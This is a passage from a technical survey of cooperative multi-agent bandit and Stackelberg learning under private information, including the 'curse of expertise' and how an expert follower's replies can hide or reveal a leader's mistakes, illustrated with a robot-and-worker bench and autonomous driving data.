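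Chang and colleagues' algorithm can now fail permanently. Suppose that after the first four rounds, the robot's inspector has passed only the left-screws piece, while the worker's inspector has passed only the right-glue piece. The robot therefore prefers left-screws and goes left, while the worker prefers right-glue and picks up glue. Both see that they played left-glue and correctly record the results under that pair. But neither learns anything new about left-screws or right-glue, so their preferences don't change and they play left-glue forever.

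This start has a probability of about 2.4%, and the agents then lose 0.8 in every later round. The expected loss from this case alone is about 0.019 a round, or 19,400 after a million rounds. Chang and colleagues use a similar example to prove that regret can be linear. In their example, the agents get stuck on a pair that loses 0.6 a round.

Reconstruction worked because each agent could calculate the other's indices. With private samples, the worker's next choice depends on verdicts the robot has not received. Seeing the worker's past actions lets the robot label its own data correctly, but not predict what the worker will do next.

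A worker who sees the part before choosing doesn't have to predict anything. When the part is on the left, the worker compares screws and glue for that position and soon tries screws again, despite the first rejection. Kao and colleagues note that their analysis also covers a leader and a follower that receive independent samples with the same mean. The leader still can't see the follower's action, so this pair has both information gaps, but its regret bound is still of order $\sqrt{ABT\log(T/\delta)}$.

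### Signalling with a deliberate mismatch

Agents that act simultaneously and have private rewards can also coordinate if they see each other's actions afterwards. Chang and Lu (2023), in *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication*, have the agents cycle through a common list of joint actions. For every joint action, each agent keeps a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the action's true average reward. If the next joint action's interval lies entirely below another's, the agent deliberately plays something else. The other agents notice the mismatch and cross that joint action off their lists.

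If left-glue is next on the list and the robot's data rule it out, the robot puts the part on the right. The worker, already holding glue, sees right-glue played instead of left-glue and crosses left-glue off, whether or not the worker's own data support this. The agents need only one such round for each joint action they eliminate, so the number of signalling rounds doesn't grow with $T$.

Chang and Lu prove regret bounds of order $\log T$ for fixed gaps and $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for any gaps. But each agent has to gather enough evidence on its own. With five agents, the team receives five samples per round, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that pooling them would divide the main term of the regret by five. The agents can't pool them because a mismatch conveys only that a joint action should be eliminated.

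An agent with a continuous range of actions can convey more than a worker who can choose only screws or glue, because it can encode a number in a single action. In *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026), agents divide the range into bins, sample each bin several times and then use one last action in the bin to encode their average reward. If five agents each take 99 samples and then send one such signal, each gains information from the other four agents' 396 samples.

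Another drawback of elimination is that if an agent wrongly rules out the best joint action, the team loses reward in every later round. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set their intervals using a value of $T$ known in advance. If $T$ is unknown, the agents can restart in blocks of doubling length, which raises the bound from order $\log T$ to $\log^2 T$. Whether they can avoid the extra logarithm is an open question.

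### When actions and rewards are both private

If the agents can't see each other's actions and also receive separate reward samples, neither reconstruction nor signalling works. Chang and colleagues instead have the agents explore on a fixed timetable, trying every joint action a set number of times in an agreed order, so each agent knows which joint action produced each reward. Each agent then plays its own part of the joint action that looks best to it until the next exploration phase. Exploration phases begin at powers of two, so the periods between them double in length.

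If the agents try each joint action $\lambda$ times in phase $\lambda$, regret is of order $\log^2 T$. On the bench, the first million rounds contain 18 phases, in which the agents try each joint action 171 times in total and lose about 257 points to exploration. They lose more when they commit to the wrong joint action.

The number of tries per phase has to grow because the commitment periods grow. If it stayed constant, the chance of a wrong commitment would shrink by a fixed factor each phase, while the length of the commitment doubled. For a small gap, the loss could then grow as a power of $T$. If the number of tries grows more slowly than $\lambda$, the long-run rate is better, but the agents wait longer before their commitments become reliable.

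This method also requires a unique best joint action. If left-screws and right-glue were equally good, the robot might commit to one and the worker to the other. More data wouldn't make this mismatch less likely, so regret would grow linearly. A follower that sees the leader's action can avoid the problem by choosing the matching action.

Feng and colleagues extend all three methods to heavy-tailed rewards, where rare extreme values make ordinary averages unreliable. They assume that the average of $|X-\mu|^{1+\varepsilon}$ is bounded, where $X$ is the reward, $\mu$ its mean and $\varepsilon$ a number between 0 and 1. When $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the variance may be infinite. The agents leave extreme rewards out of their averages, with a cutoff that rises as they gather more samples. The first two bounds below include a term proportional to $1/\Delta^{1/\varepsilon}$ for each gap $\Delta$,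 so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, halving a gap makes that term four times as large.

| Information gap | Growth of the bound | Average regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Actions hidden, reward sample shared | $\log T$ | 214 |
| Actions visible, reward samples private | $\log T$ | 4,115 |
| Actions hidden, reward samples private | $\log^2 T$ | 292 |

The last column comes from ten simulated runs with two agents, each with two actions. Elimination did worst, even though its bound grows more slowly than the one in the last row. An agent can eliminate a joint action only once two intervals separate completely, which takes eight times as many samples here as comparing indices. After about 70,000 rounds, elimination stopped losing reward, while the other two methods kept losing a little. But if their regret grows in proportion to the bounds, it will exceed elimination's only after more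 than $10^{22}$ rounds for the method in the last row and about $10^{115}$ for the method in the first.

Chang and Lu found the opposite in their simulations. Over 100,000 rounds with ordinary rewards, elimination beat both the timetable and the shared-reward method. They had chosen narrower intervals, which speed up elimination but make the agents more likely to discard a good joint action. Nguyen and colleagues narrowed the intervals without giving up the guarantee, because pass-or-fail results vary less when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. In a test with pass rates of 3% to 8%, regret levelled off near 700, compared with more than 3,000 for standard intervals. The ranking of the methods over realistic numbers of rounds therefore depends heavily on the width of the intervals.

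Feng and colleagues show that when everything is private, knowing the smallest gap would remove the extra logarithm. They leave open whether a better method could remove it without that knowledge.

### When the best joint action keeps changing

In *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (Chang and Lu, 2025), the best joint action can change from round to round. Before each round, every agent sees a list of $d$ features, called a context, for each joint action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the agents must learn the weights. If they share the reward sample, they can reconstruct each other's choices as before, and regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of joint actions.

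With private samples, the elimination method fails because a joint action that is bad now may be the best one later. Chang and Lu rely on each agent's estimates becoming accurate enough that the agents usually agree. They prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, but with a factor of $mK^{2m}$ for $m$ agents with $K$ actions each. That factor is 32 for two agents with two actions and three million for three agents with ten. A method that explores for $\sqrt T$ rounds and then stops updating its estimates achieves the same bound when actions are also hidden.

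Both results require the contexts to be random. Suppose an adversary picks them so that left-screws and right-glue are almost equally good in every round, while the other two pairs earn nothing. The agents' estimates differ slightly, so with constant probability they disagree about which good pair is better and earn nothing, which makes regret linear. Random contexts rarely make the two good pairs so close in value.

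A worker who saw the part first could match the robot's choice, and the pair would lose only the tiny difference between the two good options. Chang and Lu suggest that future work study successive moves, which might remove the dependence on the number of actions.

### When one agent receives no relevant information

In all these settings, each agent at least receives a reward that depends on the joint action. Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Decentralized Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Dynamical Systems*, study a harder case from control theory. Two agents each steer their own system, like two trucks in a convoy. The state of system $n$ changes according to

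$$x^n_{t+1} = A^n x^n_t + B^n u^n_t + w^n_t,$$

where $u^n_t$ is the agent's action, $w^n_t$ is random noise, and the matrices $A^n$ and $B^n$ are the system's dynamics. The shared cost is a quadratic function of both states and both actions, so it can penalise the trucks for drifting apart. Each agent sees its own state and remembers its own actions, but sees neither the cost nor anything about the other system.

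Asghari and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are unknown and the agents can't communicate, no learning policy has sublinear regret in every such problem. This is true even when both agents know the dynamics of system 2 and only system 1 is unknown. The best control rule for agent 2 can depend on both systems, but nothing agent 2 observes depends on system 1. Agreeing on algorithms and seeds beforehand doesn't help, because the agents never receive any common data about the unknown system.

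A worker who sees neither the part nor the verdict has the same problem. This worker cannot tell the original bench from one where screws and glue have swapped pass rates, and so behaves the same way on both. Each round with glue loses at least 0.3 on the original bench, and each round with screws loses at least 0.3 on the swapped one. Over $T$ rounds, the losses on the two benches therefore add up to at least $0.3T$, so the pair loses at least 0.15 a round on average on one of them, however well the robot learns.

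If system 2 is known, a one-way link from agent 1 to agent 2 is enough to restore learning. Agent 1 sends its state at every step, and regret is then of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. This resembles the leader-follower arrangement, except that the agents act simultaneously and the message contains a state instead of an action.

The method is a version of the common information approach. Both agents calculate the same estimate of system 2's state from their shared information. They feed this estimate and the true state of system 1 into identical copies of a single-agent learning algorithm, which gives them the same estimate of the unknown dynamics. Agent 2 then corrects its action for the difference between its true state and the shared estimate. It can do this because the correction depends only on system 2, which is known. Agent 1's ignorance of system 2's exact state raises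 the cost, but the average increase would be the same for agents that knew all the dynamics, so only the fluctuations around that average add to the regret. They add at most order $\sqrt T$.

The theorem requires both copies of the algorithm to give the same output, which the agents can ensure by sharing a random seed. In 100 simulations of one example, regret also grew at about $\sqrt T$ with arbitrary seeds, so this requirement may be stricter than necessary. However, with more than two agents, the state of every unknown system must reach every agent, because a single missing link makes linear regret unavoidable in the worst case.

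## When an expert follower hides the leader's mistakes

In the cases so far, both agents had to learn the reward function from experience. Zhao and colleagues study a case where only the leader does. Their follower is omniscient and myopic, so it always gives the best reply for the current round, and the leader sees both that reply and the reward, possibly with noise.

When the leader has a short list of actions, an expert follower makes its job easier, because a low reward can no longer come from a poor reply. Each leader action $a$ now has a fixed average reward, $\bar h(a)$, so the leader faces an ordinary bandit problem, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithmic factors, however many replies the follower has. But a leader with a continuous range of actions can't try them all. It has to predict the rewards of most actions from the few it has tried, and Zhao and colleagues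 prove that an expert follower can make this almost impossible, a problem they call the "curse of expertise".

### Learning a linear reward

A learner can predict the rewards of untried actions if it knows something about the form of the reward function. The simplest useful assumption is that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of $d$ features like the one in Chang and Lu's games with contexts:

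$$h_\theta(a,b) = \theta\cdot\phi(a,b) = \theta_1\phi_1(a,b) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(a,b).$$

The learner knows the features $\phi(a,b)$, which can be complicated functions of the actions, but not the weights $\theta$.

A single learner that controlled both actions would face a linear bandit problem, and its regret would be about $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Roughly, this is because the total error in the estimated weights is about $d/\sqrt n$ after $n$ varied rounds, so the learner loses at most about that much in the next round. Adding up $d/\sqrt n$ over $T$ rounds gives about $2d\sqrt T$. The number of joint actions doesn't matter, because every round gives information about the weights and therefore about every joint action.

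### A worker who redoes the robot's setup

Zhao and colleagues' hard case is easiest to picture as a new job at the assembly bench. The robot now has 20 adjustable settings, such as position, angle and clamping force. Its action $a$ is a vector of 20 numbers with length at most 1, and the ideal settings are an unknown vector $\theta$ of length 1. If the worker leaves the setup alone, the piece gets an average quality score of $\theta\cdot a$, which is 1 for the ideal settings and close to 0 for most others. The worker can also redo the setup by hand, which gives a score of 0.9 whatever the robot did. Let $b$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the setup that the worker redoes, and let $\Delta = 0.1$. The reward is

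$$h_\theta(a,b) = (1-b)(\theta\cdot a) + b(1-\Delta).$$

This is linear in 21 features, namely the 20 numbers in $(1-b)a$ and the number $b$ itself, so $d = 21$.

For a given $a$, the reward changes at a constant rate as $b$ increases, so the worker's best response is always one of the two extremes. If $\theta\cdot a$ is below 0.9, the worker redoes everything. If it is above 0.9, the worker leaves the setup alone. The robot therefore sees an average score of

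$$\bar h_\theta(a) = \max\{\theta\cdot a,\; 1-\Delta\}.$$

This function is flat almost everywhere. Terrible settings and fairly good ones both score 0.9 and get the reply $b = 1$. Until the robot happens to find settings that score above 0.9, it learns about the direction of $\theta$ only by ruling out the settings it tried and those close to them.

How long this takes depends on the number of settings. The following table assumes that the robot picks directions at random and always uses vectors of length 1, which give it the best chance:

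| Settings | Share of directions scoring above 0.9 | Average number of tries to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 10 | 0.008% | 12,500 |
| 20 | 0.0000014% | 72 million |

The share falls so fast because, in a space with many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. With 20 settings, only about 1.4 directions in 100 million reveal anything.

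A cleverer search would hardly help, because each failed try rules out a fraction of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of the possible ideal directions. If all directions are equally likely, the robot needs at least 36 million tries for an even chance of success. To reduce its average loss from 0.1 to 0.05, it needs at least 72 million rounds, even if the scores contain no noise. But if the worker left the setup alone for 20 noiseless rounds, the robot could find $\theta$ exactly by trying one setting at a time.

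A better worker also leaves the robot with less to gain and makes that gain much harder to find. If redoing the setup gave a score of 0.5 instead of 0.9, about 1% of directions would beat that score, and a random search would find one after about 95 tries.

The team never loses more than 0.1 a round while the worker is there to respond. If the worker went home, a robot that had not yet found good settings would score about 0 on average, not 0.9. Its regret would have been 0.1 per round all along, with no sign of this much larger problem.

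### The lower bound

Zhao and colleagues' formal theorem applies to any $d \ge 4$. There is a choice of features such that, for any algorithm the leader uses, some linear reward function gives it regret of at least order

$$T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}.$$

Even if the leader sees every reply without noise, the sample complexity is at least of order $(1/\epsilon)^{(d-2)/2}$, which grows exponentially with $d$.

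The exponent comes from the geometry of the hard case. For vectors of length 1, $\|a-\theta\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\theta\cdot a$, so the robot's settings beat the worker's 0.9 only if they lie within $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ of the ideal ones. The possible directions form the surface of a ball in $d-1$ dimensions, and this surface has $d-2$ dimensions. Each try therefore covers a share of the surface proportional to $(\sqrt\Delta)^{d-2}$, and the search takes on the order of $\Delta^{-(d-2)/2}$ tries, each losing $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is about $T^{-2/(d-2)}$, the search takes about $T$ rounds, and the total loss is about $\Delta T = T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$.

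The paper's introduction gives a higher exponent, $(d-3)/(d-2)$, than the formal theorem does, and Zhao and colleagues left the mismatch in the version they published at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. The formal theorem is the one to rely on. Its proof reduces the game to a "ReLU bandit", in which the reward is flat up to a threshold and then rises linearly. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) had proved a lower bound for that problem in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, but, as Zhao and colleagues point out in a footnote, they took the radius of the region that one try can test to be about $\epsilon$ when it is about $\sqrt\epsilon$. With the uncorrected radius, the calculation above gives exactly $(d-3)/(d-2)$, which is probably the source of the introduction's exponent.

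The corrected bound is weaker but still exponential. With 21 features, halving the average loss takes at least about 724 times as many rounds, compared with four times for a linear bandit. The uncorrected bound would give a factor of about 524,000. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) also shows, by a separate method, that ReLU bandits are intractable. Its measure of difficulty grows in proportion to $e^{d/8}$. This is convincing for large $d$, but $e^{d/8}$ is only about 12 at $d = 20$.

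As with the twin games in the section on equilibrium, the worst-case $\Delta$ shrinks as $T$ grows. In any single game $\Delta$ is fixed, and the leader's regret has two phases, a long search and then much faster learning once the leader finds an action that beats the follower's fallback. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this pattern for a single learner whose average reward is a known function of $\theta\cdot a$, and calls the search the burn-in period. Once the learner has a good enough starting action, it can treat the problem as roughly linear, and further learning adds regret of about $d\sqrt T$.

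The length of the burn-in period depends on how flat the reward is. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for the reward $(\theta\cdot a)^3$, which is nearly flat around zero, the search takes about $d^3$ rounds, or 8,000 in 20 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner can make progress because the reward still rises slightly as its action gets closer to $\theta$. (A standard UCB algorithm can need about $d^4$ rounds, or 160,000, because it does not use these small increases.) In the robot's case, the reward stays flat until the search is over.

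### What any leader can guarantee

No linear game of this kind is hopeless in the long run. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound with a covering argument, which reduces the continuous problem to a finite list of actions:

1. Choose a finite set of reward functions such that every possible one is within $\epsilon$ of some member of the set, for all joint actions. Let $N(\epsilon)$ be the smallest number of functions that achieves this.
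2. For each function in the set, find the leader's best action, assuming the follower best-responds.
3. Run an ordinary bandit algorithm on these $N(\epsilon)$ actions.

One function in the set is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, so its best action loses at most $2\epsilon$ a round. The bandit algorithm adds regret of about $\sqrt{N(\epsilon)T}$. Leaving out constants, the total is

$$\epsilon T + \sqrt{N(\epsilon)\,T}.$$

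A finer covering lowers the first term but gives the leader more actions to try. With $d$ unknown weights, $N(\epsilon)$ is about $(1/\epsilon)^d$, and the two terms balance when $\epsilon = T^{-1/(d+2)}$. The regret is then of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, and the sample complexity is at most of order $(1/\epsilon)^{d+2}$.

This method ignores the follower's replies and makes no assumption about how smooth the features are, so it covers the cases where replies are useless. It is also very slow. The table gives the power of $T$ at which regret grows, where 1 would mean no learning:

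| Features | Single learner controlling both actions | Expert follower, worst case: at least | Expert follower, worst case: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

With six features or fewer, the lower bound is no worse than the rate for a linear bandit, so the theorem shows a curse only with seven or more. With 21 features, halving the average loss takes about 8.4 million times as many rounds under the upper bound, but 724 times as many under the lower bound. Zhao and colleagues note that their lower bound would rise if the observations were noisy.

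### What the result depends on

The argument assumes that the follower is myopic and best-responds in every round, that the leader has many dimensions to search, and that the leader learns only from the reward and an uninformative reply. Changing any of these assumptions can remove the need for exponentially many rounds.

An expert who normally responds optimally is a far better partner for this robot if they occasionally make a mistake. Suppose the worker forgets to redo the setup once in a hundred rounds, and the robot can see when this happens. In those rounds the score is $\theta\cdot a$. The robot can keep each setting until the worker slips, then try the next. Without noise, it knows $\theta$ after 20 slips, or about 2,000 rounds. By then the team has lost about 220 points, whereas a random search loses more than seven million on average.

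Noise makes the slips less informative, but the number of rounds the robot needs remains manageable. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot needs about 4,800 slips, or 480,000 rounds, to come within about 0.01 of the best score. If it also can't see when the worker slips, it has to detect an average slope only a hundredth as steep, which takes about 50 million rounds. Even then, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the number of settings.

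The worker is so consistent because it is myopic. A worker that cared about later rounds might leave the setup alone on purpose, because 20 noiseless lessons lower the score by about 18 points compared with redoing the work. Zhao and colleagues leave open how such a follower should act if it doesn't know the leader's algorithm. Their follower unintentionally keeps the leader ignorant by doing good work. In Yu and Chen's game with unequal rewards, by contrast, an omniscient follower can choose its replies to mislead the leader for its own benefit.

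The number of dimensions matters only if the leader has to search them all. A robot with a list of 50 approved setups would try each one and keep the best. If a robot's initial settings scored 0.95, its score would change as soon as it adjusted them, and it could improve from there. The theorem therefore applies to a leader that starts without knowing where to search, and is much less informative about one that already performs well before it starts working with the expert.

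High dimension also weakens guarantees in a related game. *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader that knows its own reward but has to learn the follower's from its replies. If the follower's reward has $p$ features, the algorithm's regret is of order at most $T^{1-1/p}$, which is about $T^{0.95}$ for 21 features. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the game is hard. The bound grows this way because the leader commits to probabilities, which form a continuous range. Lauffer and colleagues note that a leader restricted to a finite list of definite actions could learn the follower's responses by trying each action once.

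The flatness of the reward may be the most fragile assumption. Dong and colleagues note that if the function always rose, with suitably bounded slopes, regret would grow only polynomially with the dimension. In the robot's case, a trace of its settings in the finished piece would be enough, for example if the worker's repair scored slightly higher after a better setup. More informative replies from the follower could also help, and in other linear games the leader can tell where to search from the replies alone.

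### Evidence from driving

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the curse with a self-driving car as the leader and a human driver as the follower, both trying to avoid a collision. If the car changes lanes too aggressively, the human corrects it or other road users brake and steer away. Nobody crashes, so aggressive and safe manoeuvres appear to have the same result. Zhao and colleagues give no driving data, but early tests by the self-driving car company Waymo provide some.

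In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over at any moment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) combines these miles with 65,000 miles driven without an operator in 2019 and 2020. It counts 18 actual contacts with other vehicles or people. It also simulates what the car would have done each time an operator took over, which adds 29 contacts. A record of only the actual contacts would therefore miss 29 of the 47. Of the eight most serious events, those in which an airbag did or would have deployed, five appeared only in the simulations.

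The operators' takeovers hid part of the risk, but not all of that risk came from the car's mistakes. Nearly all 47 events involved an error by another road user, and more than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have led to any contact. The simulations also depend on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted, and the figures describe the software of 2019. They show that human intervention can mask bad outcomes, but not that it makes learning exponentially slow.

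Waymo's engineers also had the simulated outcomes, which the leader in the theorem lacks, and used them to find faults and test changes to the software. The equivalent for the robot would be to estimate the score each setup would have received if the worker had left it alone. A reasonably accurate estimate would restore the linear problem.

Some shared-control systems are designed to rely on the human to compensate for the machine. The system in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (2021) gives the driver enough authority to make up for poorly performing automation. This makes the car safer, but a learner that saw only the car's final path would have less evidence of what was wrong with the automation.

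When a driver's corrections hide an automated system's mistake, the driver's effort may still reveal it. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) simulated a driver sharing the steering with an automated system. When both were following the same path, giving the automation more authority reduced the driver's effort and improved the tracking. When the driver had to avoid an obstacle and the automation's intention differed, giving the automation more authority made the driver work harder to prevent a collision.

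A car that learned only from collisions would miss the extra work the driver does to prevent them. If the shared reward fell as the driver's effort rose, a worse manoeuvre would earn less even when the driver prevented the crash. Likewise, if fixing a bad setup at the bench tires the worker more than fixing a good one, and the shared reward accounts for this fatigue, the bad setup earns less and the robot can learn from the difference.

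## When the expert's replies teach the leader

A worker who redoes almost every setup replies the same way whatever the ideal settings are, so the robot learns nothing by watching. In other tasks, the reply depends on exactly the information the robot needs. Zhao and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns from both rewards and replies. They also analyze games in which seeing the replies shortens learning, by a factor of $d$ in some and from millions of rounds to one in others.

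### Combining rewards and replies

Suppose the robot at the original bench knows that one of three reward functions is correct. For each candidate, the table gives the worker's best fastening in each fixture and the pass rate with that fastening:

| Candidate | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | screws, 0.9 | glue, 0.6 |
| 2 | glue, 0.9 | screws, 0.6 |
| 3 | screws, 0.6 | glue, 0.9 |

The robot puts a part on the left and the worker uses screws. That reply rules out candidate 2. Candidates 1 and 3 predict the same replies in both fixtures, so the robot has to use the inspector's verdicts to tell them apart. If it puts 20 parts on the left and settles on candidate 1 when at least 16 pass, it has about a 5% chance of being wrong, whichever of the two is true.

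Zhao and colleagues' algorithm does the same with any family of reward functions. Let $b_h(a)$ be the best reply to $a$ if the reward function is $h$. In each round, the leader takes three steps:

1. It finds the function $h^{\rm rep}$ that best fits the past replies and the function $h^{\rm rew}$ that best fits the past rewards, usually by least squares.
2. It keeps every function $h$ that roughly agrees with both fits on the actions taken so far:

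$$\sum_{i<t}\big\|b_h(a_i)-b_{h^{\rm rep}}(a_i)\big\|^2\le\alpha_t^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i<t}\big(\bar h(a_i)-\bar h^{\rm rew}(a_i)\big)^2\le\beta_t^2.$$

3. It takes the action with the highest value of $\bar h(a)$ under any function it has kept.

The functions that remain after step 2 form the confidence set. Step 3 is optimistic in the same way as a UCB index, because it assigns each action the highest value consistent with the evidence. If the leader sets $\alpha_t$ to infinity, it ignores the replies and the algorithm becomes a standard reward-only method.

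The thresholds $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ must be large enough that the true function is almost certainly never excluded, and small enough to exclude the wrong ones. For rewards, there is a general method for setting the threshold based on $N(\epsilon)$, the size of the covering in the last section.

The same method often fails for replies, because a good approximation would have to predict nearly the same reply as the original function for every leader action. When the worker redoes poor setups, the reply jumps from 1 to 0 as $\theta\cdot a$ passes 0.9. For any two different ideal vectors, however close, some setup scores above 0.9 with one and below 0.9 with the other, so the predicted replies differ by 1. No finite list of functions can therefore approximate this family, and the method gives no usable $\alpha_t$. Zhao and colleagues instead work out $\alpha_t$ separately for each game.

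Fitting a function to the replies can also be computationally hard, because each predicted reply is the solution to an optimization problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a leader might do better by fitting rewards and replies jointly, but leave this to future work.

### Copying the expert

Suppose the bench has two identical machines. The robot chooses the settings $a$ of one machine and the worker chooses the settings $b$ of the other. Both are vectors of $d = 20$ numbers with length 1, and the score is

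$$h_\theta(a,b) = \theta\cdot(a+b).$$

The worker knows the ideal settings $\theta$ and does best with $b=\theta$, whatever the robot does. The robot should also choose $\theta$. If it can read the worker's settings exactly, it learns $\theta$ in the first round and copies it in the second.

If the readings are noisy, the robot can average them. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each setting. After $n$ rounds, the squared error of the average is about $d\sigma^2/n$. For vectors of length 1, the robot's loss is $1-\theta\cdot a = \tfrac12\|\theta-a\|^2$, so its loss in the next round is also of order $d\sigma^2/n$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives regret of order $d\sigma^2\log T$.

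Zhao and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sigma^2(d+\log T)\log T$ for their algorithm, which grows as $\log^2 T$. The second logarithm comes from requiring the confidence sets to hold in every round with high probability. A robot that copies the average reply, rescaled to length 1, needs no confidence sets, and its expected regret grows only as $\log T$.

A robot that can't see the worker's settings faces an ordinary linear bandit, with regret of order $d\sqrt T$. It does worse than a robot that sees them because it has to vary its setup in different directions to learn from the scores how $\theta$ differs from its current setup. Near the ideal settings, these changes lower the average score. A robot that sees the worker's replies doesn't need to vary its setup, because every setup gives it the same information about $\theta$.

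With 20 settings and noise of 0.5 in every reading and score, a robot that copies the average reply loses about 30 points over a million rounds. For a robot that sees only scores, the formula gives a loss of 10,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The difference can be far larger. Zhao and colleagues change the reward to $\max\{|\theta\cdot a|,\Delta\}\,(\theta\cdot b)$, which is no longer linear in $\theta$. The worker still replies with $\theta$, but the robot's settings affect the score only if $|\theta\cdot a|$ is above $\Delta$. With $\Delta=0.9$ and no view of the replies, a random search takes about 36 million tries to find such settings. One exact reply makes the search unnecessary. (With noisy replies, regret of order $d\log T$ means that the average loss falls to $\epsilon$ after about $d/\epsilon$ rounds, up to logarithms. The paper gives $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is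 too few.)

The reply reveals the direction of $\theta$ but not its length, because a worker limited to vectors of length 1 would choose the same settings if good settings were worth half as much. The robot can copy the reply without knowing this length. But the worker must share the robot's reward, because a follower with different interests could choose misleading replies, as in Yu and Chen's games.

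### When the expert's goal is only similar

Copying works only if the leader's best action matches the follower's reply. Zhao and colleagues also consider a self-driving car and a human driver with different destinations but a shared interest in driving well. The car shouldn't copy the driver's route, but it can learn from how the person drives.

At the bench, suppose the two machines are different models with different ideal settings, $\theta_a$ for the robot's machine and $\theta_b$ for the worker's. The robot's machine adds nothing to the score until its settings are nearly right:

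$$h(a,b) = \max\{\theta_a\cdot a-\Delta,\,0\} + \theta_b\cdot b.$$

All vectors have length 1, and the robot knows that $\theta_a\cdot\theta_b\ge\zeta$. This limits the angle between the two ideals to $\varphi$, where $\cos\varphi=\zeta$.

Without the reply, the robot faces the flat reward from the last section, where a random search with 20 settings and $\Delta=0.9$ took 72 million tries on average. The reply reveals $\theta_b$ immediately, so the robot can restrict itself to settings within an angle $\varphi$ of it. Since $\theta_a$ also lies in this region, none of these settings is more than $2\varphi$ away from $\theta_a$. If $2\varphi$ is small enough, the whole region lies above the threshold and the reward there is linear. Zhao and colleagues prove that this happens when

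$$1-\zeta\le\frac{1-\Delta}{4}.$$

For $\Delta=0.9$, $\zeta$ must be at least 0.975, so the ideals can be up to 12.8 degrees apart. A UCB algorithm that stays inside the region then has regret of order $d\sqrt T$.

For short runs, the robot might do just as well by copying $\theta_b$. Copying loses at most $1-\zeta=0.025$ per round, but this loss never shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $0.025\,T$ exceeds $20\sqrt T$ only after 640,000 rounds.

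A robot that overestimates how similar the ideals are can exclude its best settings. Suppose it assumes an angle of at most 12.8 degrees when the true angle is 30. The best settings it still allows are then 17.2 degrees from $\theta_a$, and it loses at least 0.045 in every round. But it may be able to detect the error, because eventually no ideal vector inside the region will fit the scores.

The condition on the angle can be relaxed. Zhao and colleagues require every setting in the region to be above the threshold, but a leader can also start from one good setting and stay near it, as Rajaraman and colleagues' learner does after its burn-in period. With the worker's reply as the starting action, their theorem gives regret of order $d\sqrt T$ in this game and requires only $1-\zeta\le\tfrac34(1-\Delta)$. For $\Delta=0.9$, this allows an angle of 22 degrees. (The robot must also be able to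 use vectors slightly shorter than 1, and the constant in the bound depends on $\Delta$.)

If the ideals may be further apart than this, the reply still shrinks the region the robot has to search. Zhao and colleagues apply the covering argument from the last section to that region alone. The regret is then at most of order

$$\big(C_\zeta^{\,d}\,T^{d+1}\big)^{1/(d+2)},\qquad C_\zeta=\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}.$$

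The paper says that this bound improves as $\zeta$ decreases, but the formula shows the opposite. $C_\zeta$ is the sine of the largest possible angle between the ideals, so it falls as $\zeta$ rises and the reply becomes a better guide. The number of rounds needed for a given average loss is proportional to $C_\zeta^{\,d}$. For 20 settings, leaving out constants:

| $\zeta$ | Largest angle between the ideals | Rounds needed, relative to no visible reply |
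|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | all of them |
| 0.2 | 78° | two thirds |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 in 18 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 1 in 27,000 |

Even a loose connection between the goals is valuable when there are many dimensions to search. But the unguided bound is so large that 1/27,000 of it can still be impractical.

### A reply that is clearer than the reward

A reply can also help without revealing any of the ideal settings directly. Suppose the robot sets up a machine and the worker chooses its speed $b$, between $-1$ and 1, where negative speeds run it in reverse. A well-adjusted machine benefits from running faster, but speed also causes wear:

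$$h_\theta(a,b) = 2b\,(\theta\cdot a) - b^2.$$

The worker's best speed is $b=\theta\cdot a$, and the pair then earns $\bar h(a)=(\theta\cdot a)^2$. This is the simplest case of Zhao and colleagues' polynomial game. For a whole number $k$, the general form is

$$h_\theta(a,b) = 2kb\,(\theta\cdot a)-(2k-1)\,|b|^{2k/(2k-1)}.$$

The best reply is $(\theta\cdot a)^{2k-1}$ and the reward is $(\theta\cdot a)^{2k}$. (The paper's definition also raises the whole expression to the power $2k$. That must be a slip, because it would change both the best reply and the reward from those the paper goes on to use.)

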